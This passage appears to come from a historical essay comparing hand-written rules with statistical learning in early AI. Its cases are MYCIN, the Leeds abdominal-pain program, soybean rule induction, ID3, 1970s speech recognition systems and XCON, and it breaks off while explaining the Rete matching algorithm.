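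The evaluators often disagreed with one another. In all three cases where MYCIN did not win majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and the evaluators who objected preferred two drugs. In one of these cases, four evaluators had themselves chosen penicillin alone. The physicians who treated the patients, however, gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

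Nobody used MYCIN on a hospital ward. The team had retired its knowledge of infections in 1978, the year before the trial appeared. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, lists the practical obstacles. Few physicians wanted to type answers to 50 questions, and some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building that the team had not connected to MYCIN. Better and cheaper equipment would have removed some of these obstacles, but it would not have changed where MYCIN's knowledge came from.

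### Why its designers turned down probability

Most diagnostic programs of the time combined evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information. MYCIN's designers started with probabilities too. Edward Shortliffe, who developed the program for his doctorate, and Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL, explained their change of mind in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975). They and their colleagues returned to the subject in the book. Their reasons concern data, compute and the need to persuade physicians, to very different degrees.

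The main obstacle to statistical diagnosis was a shortage of data. The full form of Bayes' rule needs the probability of every combination of findings under every disease. With 30 yes-or-no findings there are more than a billion combinations for each disease, and no hospital has seen enough patients to estimate them. Assuming that the findings are independent within each disease reduces the billion numbers to 30. Charniak (1983) defended the Bayesian approach in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, but reported that most researchers on AI in medicine called such assumptions "absurd". The MYCIN team considered asking its experts to estimate the missing probabilities, but the experts could not or would not supply enough of them, though they would give one rough number per rule.

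The cost of computing hardly explains why MYCIN used certainty factors instead of standard probability. A billion numbers per disease would have exceeded the memory of a PDP-10, but nobody had those numbers. Treating the findings as independent would have required very little memory or arithmetic. The cost of computing did influence some small details of MYCIN. The program stored certainty factors as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 because arithmetic with fractions was slower in its version of Lisp, and one advantage of the revised formula for combining them was that MYCIN could keep one running total per hypothesis instead of two.

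The designers also thought it important that the program explain its advice. They assumed that physicians would not take advice from a program they could not question, and that the law discouraged physicians from prescribing drugs without understanding why. Rules written in medical vocabulary made explanation easy. Shortliffe and Buchanan found that their experts did not reason as probability theory requires. An expert might say that certain findings supported streptococcus at 0.7. Probability theory then assigns 0.3 to "not streptococcus", but the expert would not agree that the same findings were evidence against streptococcus.

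The team also had a reason for using rules that was unrelated to practical constraints. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, it wanted to demonstrate that symbolic rules were sufficient for medical problems on which others had mostly used statistics, so it chose rules as the approach to test. It did not compare them with a statistical program on the same patients.

The MYCIN team had some of the data needed to learn rules from cases. Yu and colleagues mention that hundreds of cases from the records of three hospitals had helped to shape the rules. The team said that it lacked the resources to experiment with learning. It also expected technical difficulty, since when a program chains several rules together it is hard to tell which of them caused a wrong answer. A few hundred cases was also a small number for this problem. MYCIN's rules linked evidence to 25 organisms, so 500 cases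 would have supplied about 20 for each, and fewer for the rare ones.

In 1976 Barclay Adams, of Massachusetts General Hospital, showed mathematically that the formulas for certainty factors, read as statements about probability, depend on assumptions of independence, the same kind of assumption that had made Bayes' rule unattractive. Members of the MYCIN project had noticed many of the same limitations. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they kept the certainty-factor model partly because time was short but mostly because the program was already performing well.

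### Acute abdominal pain at Leeds

While Stanford was starting on MYCIN, a group at the University of Leeds in England accepted the independence assumption. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues worked on acute abdominal pain, which may come from appendicitis and need an operation within hours, or may go away without anyone finding a cause. Their program chose among seven diagnoses. They collected the records of 600 patients on standard forms and counted how often each finding occurred with each diagnosis.

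A worked example needs only three diagnoses and two findings. The percentages are invented.

| | Appendicitis | Perforated ulcer | Pain with no specific cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Of these, have pain at the lower right | 75% | 5% | 30% |
| Probability after this finding | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Of these, have tense abdominal muscles | 70% | 90% | 20% |
| Probability after both findings | 80% | 2% | 18% |

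Each figure in the third row is a share multiplied by the percentage below it, which gives 0.225, 0.005 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.41, turns them back into probabilities. The next finding updates these probabilities in the same way. The multiplication assumes that, among patients with appendicitis, those with pain at the lower right are no more likely than the others to have tense muscles. This is probably false, so the program counts related findings twice and ends up too confident, though it can still rank the right diagnosis first.

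With seven diagnoses and, say, 40 findings, a consultation takes fewer than 300 multiplications. Collecting the counts takes one pass through 600 forms, or 24,000 entries. A computer of the 1960s could do either in seconds, and a patient person with a desk calculator could do the multiplications.

De Dombal and colleagues reported the trial in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), in the British Medical Journal. The program diagnosed 304 patients as they arrived and was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. The trial was larger than MYCIN's, used real admissions instead of selected summaries, and judged each answer against the patient's eventual diagnosis instead of evaluators' opinions.

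In a companion study of 472 patients, the group ran the same calculation with two sets of numbers, one counted from the 600 records and one estimated by six clinicians. The program did better than the unaided doctors with the counted frequencies but not with the clinicians' estimates. Stanford had built MYCIN on expert estimates because they were easy to get. Such estimates worked less well than counted frequencies at Leeds, although MYCIN's experts supplied rules as well as numbers.

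The doctors at Leeds also improved during the trial. De Dombal and colleagues reported in 1974 that the proportion of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose again after the trial ended. They suggested that doctors benefited from constant feedback and the discipline of recording findings for a computer. So the program's advice was not the only thing that helped patients, and perhaps not the main one.

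When a group in Copenhagen applied the Leeds system to Danish patients in the mid-1970s, it was less accurate than it had been in Leeds, and later users elsewhere had similar trouble. Hospitals differ in how common each disease is, which is easy to correct by changing the first row of the table. Differences in what doctors mean by "tense" are harder to correct, because the frequencies depended on how Leeds doctors described their patients as well as on the patients themselves.

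A trial in eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients, had better results. In *Computer Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, Adams and colleagues (1986) found that the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after the system was introduced, and the rate of burst appendices fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. These figures compare one period with an earlier one and include the effect of forms and feedback, so they show the value of the whole package. The conditions were also much less favourable than those that produced the 91.8% of 1972. Aikins's worry about the East Coast suggests that MYCIN's rules would have met similar problems if they had been used elsewhere.

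### Soybean diseases: rules learned from examples

Leeds and Stanford worked on different diseases, so their scores do not show which method was better. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, made a direct comparison on soybean diseases in their 1980 paper *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*.

Michalski and Chilausky had 630 cases of 15 soybean diseases, each with a confirmed diagnosis. A questionnaire described each plant by 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall, the state of the leaves and the position of any cankers (sunken dead patches) on the stem. They wrote the rules for one version of the diagnosis program after interviewing a plant pathologist. For the other version, a learning program called AQ11 derived the rules from 290 of the cases. They tested both versions on the remaining 340.

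AQ11 produced rules of the same general kind as the expert's. For each disease, it picked one example plant and searched for short lists of conditions that fitted that plant and excluded every plant with another disease. It kept the best list as a rule, set aside all the examples the rule covered, and started again from one of those left over. Under one of these rules, which a pathologist can read and dispute, a plant with normal leaves, an abnormal stem and brown cankers below the soil line has Rhizoctonia root rot.

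The learned rules put the correct disease first in 97.6% of the test cases, compared with 71.8% for the expert's rules. The computing was modest. The training table had about 10,000 entries, and a 1-MIPS machine could have read it a thousand times, at ten instructions an entry, in under two minutes.

The gap probably exaggerates the machine's advantage, because the researchers had only one expert and his rules could have been better. Donald Michie, the founder of AI research at Edinburgh, later summarised a larger version of the experiment with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. In that version, the expert's original rules scored 83%, his rules after interactive revision scored 93%, and the machine's rules scored over 99%. More interviewing would have narrowed the gap further, but it would have taken more of the expert's time.

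People who knew the plants had supplied the correct diagnoses, so people could evidently tell the diseases apart, but the expert could not fully state how he did it. It was easier to get an expert to label examples than to state rules, and in this case the examples produced a better program.

### Quinlan's decision trees

The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed an even simpler method, ID3, in the late 1970s, after Michie challenged him to predict from a few features of a chess position whether one side would soon lose. ID3 builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict.

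At every step the program must choose the question that does most to sort the examples. Quinlan measured disorder in bits. If a fraction p of the examples are "yes" and the rest, q, are "no", the disorder is

-p × log₂ p - q × log₂ q

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the examples agree. In his *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) he illustrated this with fourteen mornings, nine suitable for some activity and five not, for a disorder of 0.94. Asking about the outlook divides them into five sunny mornings (two suitable), four overcast ones (all suitable) and five rainy ones (three suitable). The average disorder of these groups, weighted by their size, is 0.69, so the question gains 0.25 bits. Asking about humidity would gain 0.15 and asking about temperature only 0.03. ID3 therefore asks about the outlook first, stops at the overcast group, where the verdict is always yes, and repeats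 the process on the sunny and rainy groups.

Building a decision tree takes only counting. The work is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features times the number of questions in the tree. For the soybean table and a tree of 30 questions, that is about 300,000 steps, or a few seconds at 1 MIPS. By the early 1980s people could buy descendants of ID3 for personal computers.

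British Petroleum used this kind of software for GASOIL, a program that helps engineers design the equipment that separates gas from oil. Engineers supplied example cases, and the software derived more than 2,000 rules from them. The project took about one person-year, which Michie compared with 100 person-years for MYCIN. The comparison is unfair to MYCIN, whose team was inventing its techniques, and Michie had a commercial interest in induction software. But even if the MYCIN figure is reduced tenfold, GASOIL took much less work. In terms of the cost formula, the method saved most of the hand work and added almost no computing.

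### Why the rules spread

People went on writing rules after a learning program that needed little computing had matched the experts on a 1970s machine. The Leeds program did better than senior clinicians in 1972, about ten years before the boom in hand-built expert systems. Michalski and Chilausky published their result just before companies started hiring knowledge engineers in large numbers. Computing was cheap enough for every method in these studies, so its price cannot explain the choice among them.

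Part of the answer is that rules can be written without records of past cases. A company that wanted a program for some narrow task often had a specialist on staff but nothing comparable to the 600 standard forms. The MYCIN team made this route easier by removing the medical knowledge from its program, leaving a general tool, EMYCIN, that others could add their own rules to. One system built with it interpreted lung function tests and another advised engineers on analysing structures. The rule-based programs also promised to do more than the statistical ones: the Leeds program named a disease, while MYCIN recommended a drug as well, calculated the dose from the patient's weight and warned about kidney failure.

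Being able to explain a conclusion was a real advantage over giving a bare probability, but explanations did not require hand-written rules. AQ11's rules and Quinlan's trees are as readable as rules written by an expert. A Bayesian program can also list which findings raised the probability of appendicitis and by how much, and in 1984 David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones described a system for indigestion that presented its evidence this way. MYCIN's explanations showed which rule had applied but not the medical reasons behind it, and the team found that students learned little from them.

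The division of the research community probably mattered as much. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, says the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability". This is slightly exaggerated, given the origins of certainty factors. But researchers in pattern recognition, whose programs did learn from data, formed a largely separate community, often in engineering schools. De Dombal published in a medical journal and Michalski and Chilausky in one on policy analysis, so a student trained on the AI textbooks of the 1970s could easily have missed both. Certainty factors, by contrast, became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based programs, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

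People resisted probability partly because a practical way to use it had not yet been developed. In 1975 the choice seemed to be between estimating a billion numbers and making the absurd assumption that findings do not depend on one another. In the mid-1980s Judea Pearl, at the University of California, developed Bayesian networks, or belief networks, which record which findings depend on which. If each of 30 findings depends on the disease and on at most two other findings, 120 numbers per disease are enough. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* concludes that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of MYCIN's method. The calculations can take very long when the dependencies are tangled, but modest networks did not require new hardware.

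A serious objection to drawing much from these cases is that the problems were small and people had prepared the inputs. A doctor had pressed the patient's abdomen and decided that the muscles were tense. Somebody had looked at the soybean plant and ticked the box for brown cankers. The learning programs used only these recorded findings. Dhar writes that in machine learning generally, a person had to describe a medical scan in terms such as "inflammation" before a program could use it, and that this work itself became a bottleneck. A single photograph of a million pixels would have held about a hundred times as much data as the whole soybean training table. Learning to recognise the disease from photographs was out of reach at 1 MIPS, so compute may well have determined how far learning could go beyond such tables.

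This objection limits what the cases prove about learning, but it does little to support the claim that people wrote rules because computing was expensive. MYCIN and the pathologist's soybean rules also depended on prepared inputs, and the soybean rules used the same questionnaire as AQ11. For tasks like these, a group with a few hundred good records and a 1975 computer could have either written rules by hand or learned from the records, and the evidence from Leeds and Illinois favoured learning, which most AI researchers were not using.

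## Speech recognition by expert knowledge and by statistics

Diagnosis programs started from a short list of findings that a person had already drawn up about the patient or plant. A speech program has to find the words in a raw signal, which in one system of the 1970s consisted of 10,000 measurements of a microphone's output every second. This is hard because speakers run their words together, and the same vowel sounds different beside different consonants. In 1971 DARPA, then called ARPA, gave several teams the same speech recognition goals and the same five-year deadline, which was the closest the period came to a controlled comparison.

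### The goals of 1971

Allen Newell chaired the study group that wrote the goals for ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the main ones. A program had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It would have a 1,000-word vocabulary, an artificial grammar and a narrow subject. Its semantic errors had to be limited to fewer than 10% of sentences, and it could use about 300 million instructions per second of speech (MIPSS). A semantic error meant extracting the wrong request, so mishearing a small word did not count if the request was still right.

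The group had actually written "a few times real-time" on a machine of 100 MIPS, which no AI laboratory had. A typical test sentence lasted 2.6 seconds, and the computing allowed for it would have taken 13 minutes at 1 MIPS. The planners evidently expected speech to need far more computing than AI programs usually had.

The study group also recommended that researchers use many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from the acoustic signal up to the meaning of the sentence, as Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. People expected the higher levels to need breakthroughs in AI. ARPA's main contractors were Carnegie Mellon University, the System Development Corporation (SDC), the research institute SRI and the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). BBN's contract was worth $1,041,261, according to its progress report *Speech Understanding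 Systems*.

### Hearsay-II: a shared blackboard

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built Hearsay-II on the study group's model. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes a set of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that never call one another. They communicate through a shared store of data, the blackboard. Each entry is a hypothesis about a stretch of the recording, with a credibility rating. A knowledge source becomes eligible to run when an entry it can use appears. When it runs, it writes its conclusions on the blackboard for others to use.

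One example is a question to a database of papers on AI, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The main steps were these:

1. One knowledge source cut the recording into segments and scored each against 98 labels for speech sounds.
2. Another proposed likely syllables, usually three to eight rivals at each position.
3. Another looked up the words containing those syllables, typically about 50 of the 1,011 in the vocabulary.
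4. Another joined neighbouring words that the grammar would probably allow, and a few of the best strings became starting points.
5. Others predicted every word that could come before or after a string, checked each prediction against the sound, and extended the string until it covered the sentence.

A scheduler chose which eligible action to run next, favouring those that built on the most credible hypotheses. The program needed this because its lower levels were unreliable. The third step found only about 75% of the spoken words, and it ranked a correct word between fourth and fifth on average, against about 20 competitors. In one test, the scheduler cut the error rate from 48% to 29% and more than halved the processing time.

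Even Hearsay-II took some of its knowledge from data. The rules for syllables carried probabilities that a training program had computed from recordings labelled by hand, and the system needed 20 to 30 sample sentences from the speaker. People wrote the grammar, the pronunciations and the scheduling policy.

### Harpy: one network and a beam

Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student in the same group, used similar knowledge differently. Before processing any speech, his program, Harpy, combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the rules for how sounds change where words meet into a single network. Each path through the network represented the sounds of one permitted sentence.

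Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar that allows six sentences: "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". All six paths share the node for "please", then divide. Harpy's compiler replaced each word in such a network with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations. For the full vocabulary of 1,011 words, the result had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile on a KL-10, about as much computing as it then took to recognise a thousand sentences.

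To recognise a sentence, Harpy moved through the network one segment of sound at a time. At each segment it extended every surviving path to the nodes that could come next and added a score for how well each node matched the sound. If two paths met at a node, it kept the better one. It then dropped every path whose score fell too far below the best. If the limit were 20 points and three paths had lost 50, 55 and 80 points, Harpy would keep the first two and drop the third.

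This technique is called beam search. It keeps more paths when a sound is unclear, because more of them have similar scores. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes. It could still lose the right sentence, but only if that sentence matched the speech poorly over a fairly long stretch, whereas Hearsay-II often had to decide from a word or two.

### The results of 1976

Four systems reached the final tests in September 1976. SRI's system never ran on real speech with a large vocabulary. The figures below come from a comparison that Erman and colleagues reprint.

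| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Words that could come next, on average | Semantic errors | MIPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | – | many | – | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy, the winner, used the least computing, about a tenth of the amount allowed and a third of what Hearsay-II used. Reddy's group also ran a version on a PDP-11 minicomputer, with the network stored on disk. Its speed and accuracy were comparable to Harpy's on an older PDP-10.

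The comparison is less controlled than the shared goals suggest. HWIM answered questions about travel and had to cope with six times as many possible next words as Harpy, so its 56% does not show that its design was worse. The count of next words is also a poor measure of difficulty. If a ten-word sentence offers a hundred choices at one point and no choice elsewhere, the average is about 11, but the program has only one decision to make. Researchers at IBM later replaced this measure with perplexity, which uses the geometric mean of the choices and gives 1.6 for the same sentence.

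Harpy and Hearsay-II shared a task, a grammar and test data, but Hearsay-II's 9% error rate means two wrong sentences out of 22. A program with Harpy's error rate would get at least that many wrong about three times in ten by chance. Reddy gives 16% for Hearsay-II on about a hundred sentences from its training data, which suggests that the 22-sentence test made its error rate look too low. The two programs differ far more clearly in speed than in accuracy.

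Erman and colleagues give three reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. Searching its compiled network took so little computation that it could consider more possibilities. It had better rules for the joins between words, because of an accident of scheduling. Its builders had also tested and corrected it much more, partly because each test took less computing time. At 1 MIPS, HWIM would have taken about 45 hours to process 124 sentences of average length, and Harpy two and a half. That supports Moravec's claim that researchers who can run more trials learn faster, but Harpy's advantage came from a better method on the same kind of computer.

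### Dragon and hidden Markov models

Harpy's network came from Dragon, a statistical program that James Baker, another student at Carnegie Mellon, had demonstrated in April 1974. Dragon represented all its knowledge as a hidden Markov model, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities for moving between them and for producing particular symbols in each one. The states are called hidden because the listener observes only the symbols.

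Take an invented model of the word "two", with one state for the T and one for the vowel. Every hundredth of a second it produces a symbol, then either stays in its state or moves on, each with probability 0.5. The T state produces "hiss" with probability 0.8 and "hum" with 0.2, and the vowel state produces them with 0.1 and 0.9. The recording is hiss, hum, hum. Either the model moved to the vowel after the first symbol or it did so after the second:

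- After the first: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 for the symbols, times 0.5 three times for the moves, which gives 0.081.
- After the second: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 for the symbols, times the same moves, which gives 0.018.

The probability that "two" would produce this recording is the sum, 0.099. A recogniser can compare that with the sums for other words, or compare only each word's most probable path, and nobody has to mark where the T ends. Training works on the same principle, adjusting the probabilities until the model makes the recorded examples as likely as it can.

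Under the Markov assumption, the next step depends only on the current state, so the program can keep just the best path to each state and discard the rest. The work then grows in proportion to the number of states, although the number of possible paths grows far faster. Dragon examined every state at every step, so it was certain to find the best path by its own scoring.

Averaged over several tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, while the group's earlier program Hearsay-I, which used separate knowledge sources, got 69% wrong. Dragon needed 14 to 50 million instructions per second of speech, and Hearsay-I needed 3 to 15. In 1974 the statistical method was therefore more accurate but needed more computation, as the compute explanation would predict. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, grew out of a systematic comparison of the two. He kept Dragon's network and its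 delayed decisions, dropped its transition probabilities and searched only a few of the best paths. Harpy was faster than Dragon would have been and more accurate than either earlier program.

### IBM's statistical programme

IBM had started a speech group in 1972. Jelinek (2009) writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that it did so because it feared computers would soon be fast enough for every purpose and customers would stop buying better ones, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use a great deal of computing. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell, took over the group that summer.

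He and his colleagues treated a speaker as the sender of a message through a noisy channel. If A is the sound and W a possible string of words, the recogniser should choose the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule this is the W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W at all. Suppose the sound has a probability of 0.006 if the speaker said "till" and 0.004 if the speaker said "tell", but in this setting "till Bob" has a probability of 0.001 and "tell Bob" 0.005. The products are 0.000006 for "till" and 0.00002 for "tell", so the recogniser chooses "tell". Hearsay-II also weighed sound against grammar, but with rating schemes that its designers called ad hoc. IBM's formula put both kinds of evidence on one scale,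 and the group could estimate each factor separately from examples.

The first task needed no data about language, because the group wrote an artificial grammar of 250 words and set its probabilities. P(W) was therefore exact. The grammar generated sentences such as "Some matters survive never between those systems". Only the acoustic model needed recordings. The group reduced each hundredth of a second of sound to one of 200 symbols, chosen by a computation on sample speech, and trained its hidden Markov models on the results. By 1978 the system recognised these sentences with almost no errors. Without the grammar, it got 8.8% of words wrong.

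Around that time the group turned to real English, using sentences from IBM's internal correspondence with a 5,000-word vocabulary, and so had to estimate P(W). One of its linguists, Stan Petrick, had offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group used trigrams instead, estimating the probability of each word from the two before it by counting how often the three appeared in sequence in a body of text.

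Five thousand words can form 125 billion trigrams, so no collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. If the recogniser gave every missing trigram a probability of zero, it would reject valid sentences. The group therefore blended three estimates of a word's probability, based on the previous two words, the previous word alone, and the word's overall frequency. For example, a word might never follow a certain pair in the sample, but follow the second word of that pair 2% of the time and make up 0.1% of the text. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would then give it a probability of 0.0061.

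The system, called Tangora after a champion typist, could recognise sentences read aloud in essentially real time by 1984, using IBM array processors, which do the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers. To achieve this, the group made speakers pause between words and trained the acoustic model separately for each speaker. *The Statistical Underground*, an unsigned online history from KubeDojo, adds that the group's experiments up to 1983 took substantial computer time per sentence. By 1988 a version based on a personal computer ran in real time.

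IBM had plenty of computers, but Baker had arrived at the same approach at Carnegie Mellon and run it on a university PDP-10. IBM later hired him and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher. A product needed to run in real time, but a program fifty times slower than the speaker was good enough to show that the method worked. McCarthy had made the same point to Moravec about vision. Computing power therefore does not explain why IBM's group thought of speech statistically. Their training explains it at least in part, since Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory.

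Data became more important once the group stopped using artificial sentences. A company whose letters were already on computers could count trigrams, but a university group working on questions to a library database had little text to count. In a research project summary, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science traces the maxim "There's no data like more data" to IBM's programme from 1972, though the maxim fits the later work better than the early experiments. Jelinek recalls that his colleagues were "sure" a grammatical model would beat trigrams. To build one, they commissioned in 1987 a collection of English sentences with their grammar marked.

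IBM's group also had more time. ARPA's programme ended in 1976, two years after Dragon's first demonstration, whereas IBM's programme had been running for twelve years when Tangora could recognise speech in real time.

### Shared tests in the 1980s

Statistical methods spread slowly. Zue wrote in *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* (1991) that researchers had first applied hidden Markov models to speech nearly twenty years earlier, but that the models had won wide acceptance only in the last few years. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that linguists knew no such simple model could describe a natural language, and that AI experts doubted it could represent the higher levels of knowledge. Supporters replied that the model only had to approximate language well enough to choose between candidate sentences. Jelinek's group taught its methods in courses in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria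 in 1986.

DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s as part of its Strategic Computing Initiative, this time giving its contractors common data as well as common goals. Every contractor worked on Resource Management, a task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words that consisted of questions about naval vessels in the Pacific. They trained their systems on the same kind of recordings and followed the same scoring procedures. Zue says researchers had previously used speech collected in their own laboratories and had often been careless about separating training sentences from test sentences.

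| System | Task | Condition | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN and MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Resource Management | Trained for each speaker | under 2% |
| Sphinx (Carnegie Mellon) | Resource Management | Any speaker | 4.5% |
| Tangora (IBM) | Dictation, 5,000 words | Trained for each speaker, with pauses | 2.9% |
| Tangora (IBM) | Dictation, 20,000 words | Trained for each speaker, with pauses | 5.4% |

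All of these systems used hidden Markov models. Two came from institutions that had built knowledge-based systems for ARPA in the 1970s. Carnegie Mellon had moved from Hearsay-II to Sphinx. BBN compared rule-based methods with network decoding in a report on its new design, and chose a hidden Markov model that could also use the acoustic features phoneticians cared about.

Sphinx was tested under much harder conditions than Harpy, so its error rates were little or no better than the 3% of words Harpy got wrong in 1976. Sphinx recognized speakers it had not been trained on, and its grammar allowed the equivalent of 60 equally likely words at each point. Strings of spoken digits allow a fairer comparison. Harpy made 7% errors on them without training for the speaker, and up to 11% over the telephone. By about 1990 an AT&T system, which like Sphinx used a hidden Markov model, made 1.4% errors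 on telephone-quality speech from any speaker.

### Compute, data and common tests

Zue credits the progress of the 1980s first to hidden Markov models, then to large shared collections of speech, then to standard tests, and last to computers. He says computers helped "indirectly", because fast machines with cheap storage shortened the time between having an idea and testing it. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, Janet Baker, Deng, Glass and colleagues (2009) call cheaper computing "instrumental" and both common data and benchmark tests "critical". Like Zue, they regard the introduction of statistical methods as the largest single change. These are judgments by people who took part, and neither paper tries to measure each effect separately.

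Training a hidden Markov model on a sentence whose words are known involves only the states for those words, perhaps a hundred. An hour of speech has 360,000 hundredths of a second, so each pass through the data takes about 36 million state updates. At roughly 50 instructions an update, ten passes would take about five hours at 1 MIPS, so a laboratory with a PDP-10 to itself could have trained such a model overnight in 1976. Storage was a tighter limit, since an hour of speech at Hearsay-II's sampling rate fills about 40 megabytes.

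Speech recognition improved greatly in years when, according to Moravec, the typical AI researcher's machine got no faster, which also counts against compute as the main cause. IBM was an exception because it had array processors, and some other speech groups probably also had more computing power than the typical researcher.

Shared recordings changed the economics more directly. D, the price of examples in the cost formula, had been high enough for speech that most teams trained on a few dozen sentences from each speaker. When DARPA paid once for recordings that everybody could use, D fell close to zero for each team. A statistical system could turn the new recordings into better probabilities with machine time. A team with hand-written rules had to spend more on wages to use them, because people had to listen to the system's errors and work out what to change. Common tests then let teams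 compare the two kinds of system, and a team could see within months whether its approach was falling behind. Dictation was also easier to score than medical advice, since anyone who can spell can write down the right answer, whereas MYCIN's evaluators had disagreed about the right prescription.

Computing power had a much larger effect on when speech recognition became a product. In 1976 Reddy predicted that a $20,000 system for connected speech would exist within ten years, but it took longer. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems, whose stated mission was to make the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Its program for continuous dictation, NaturallySpeaking, took fifteen years to develop. Huang, Baker and Reddy attribute its success to simplified algorithms that made better use of the available computing power, and say that its error rate did not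 distinguish it from other systems.

Small ideas mattered, and some came from phonetics. The sound of a consonant depends on its neighbours, so IBM gave each speech sound a separate model for every pair of neighbours. With about 50 sounds this makes 125,000 models, far too many to train, so the group used decision trees to merge contexts that had similar effects. Zue reports that models of this kind cut word errors by about half. His laboratory at MIT, still looking for ways to use what phoneticians knew, divided the work between scientists and the computer. A speech scientist proposed a measurement, such as the centre of gravity of a vowel's frequencies. The computer then tried every setting of the measurement's upper and lower limits on a large set of recordings to find which best separated vowels made at the front of the mouth from those made at the back.

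## Writing and maintaining rules at scale in XCON and Cyc

A company with a rule-based program had to pay people to change the rules for as long as the program was in use, whereas a speech group could improve a statistical recogniser by adding recordings. The best record of this expense is for XCON, which configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it under the name R1, and he and Digital's staff published figures on it through much of the 1980s.

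### From an order to a set of diagrams

Digital let customers choose their own components for a VAX minicomputer, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. About a fifth of the orders were incomplete. Technical editors at the assembly plants worked out where everything should go and gave diagrams to the technicians who built the machine. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the work was slow, and Digital had tried and failed several times to automate it with ordinary programs.

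XCON took in a customer's order and returned a corrected order, with diagrams for the 90 or so components of a typical machine showing which board went into which slot and which cable joined which devices. It used a database that described each of the 420 components available for the VAX by about eight properties, such as voltage and size. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that the system also had 772 rules, of which 480 were for configuring computers. The rest handled tasks such as counting parts and printing the results.

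The program went through six subtasks in order, from checking the order to choosing the cables. In the second subtask it filled the processor's cabinets, and each module it placed there needed a power supply. Suppose it has just installed an adaptor for the Unibus, the channel that connects slower devices. The order includes a spare power supply but no regulator, a part that this adaptor also needs. Three of the rules for this step are, in plain English:

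- Rule A: if a module is in a cabinet, there is room for its power supply and a supply is available, put the supply in.
- Rule B: if the same is true, the module is a Unibus adaptor and no regulator is available, add a regulator to the order.
- Rule C: if the same is true, the module is a Unibus adaptor and a regulator is available, put in both the supply and the regulator.

Rules A and B both apply. XCON's inference engine, which McDermott called the interpreter, selects the more specialised rule and adds a regulator to the order. Rules A and C now apply, and the interpreter selects C and installs both parts. When no more rules for power supplies apply, a default rule ends the step.

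XCON almost never had to undo a decision, because McDermott had arranged the subtasks so that each choice affected only parts of the machine that were still undecided. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible actions at each, and no computer could have tried all the combinations. The one exception was fitting the Unibus modules into boxes. XCON first tried the best electrical sequence, then a slightly worse one, then any sequence that fitted, and if none did, it added another box to the order. Human configurers, especially novices, backtracked more often than the program did.

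The DENDRAL team had made the same trade in chemistry, replacing search with rules. But the interpreter still had to determine which rules applied at every step, and that could take a lot of computing.

### The cost of matching rules to facts

In a program with 1,000 rules of three conditions each and 100 facts in memory, the simplest interpreter would test every rule against every ordered set of three facts. That is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, tests for each rule and a billion for the whole program. Even at one instruction per test, a 1-MIPS machine would need about 17 minutes to choose a single action, and more than eleven days to process an order that took 1,000 actions.

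Charles Forgy, also at Carnegie Mellon, avoided nearly all of this work with an algorithm called Rete, Latin for "net". In such programs, one action changes only a few facts, so the interpreter can keep most of its matches from one cycle to the next. Many rules also share conditions, so it can test a shared condition once for all of those rules.

Rule A shows how the algorithm works. Suppose the 100 facts include 12 modules in cabinets, 6 spaces for power supplies and 2 available supplies.

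1. As each fact arrives, the interpreter tests it against the single conditions and adds it to the list for each condition it meets. This produces lists of 12, 6 and 2.
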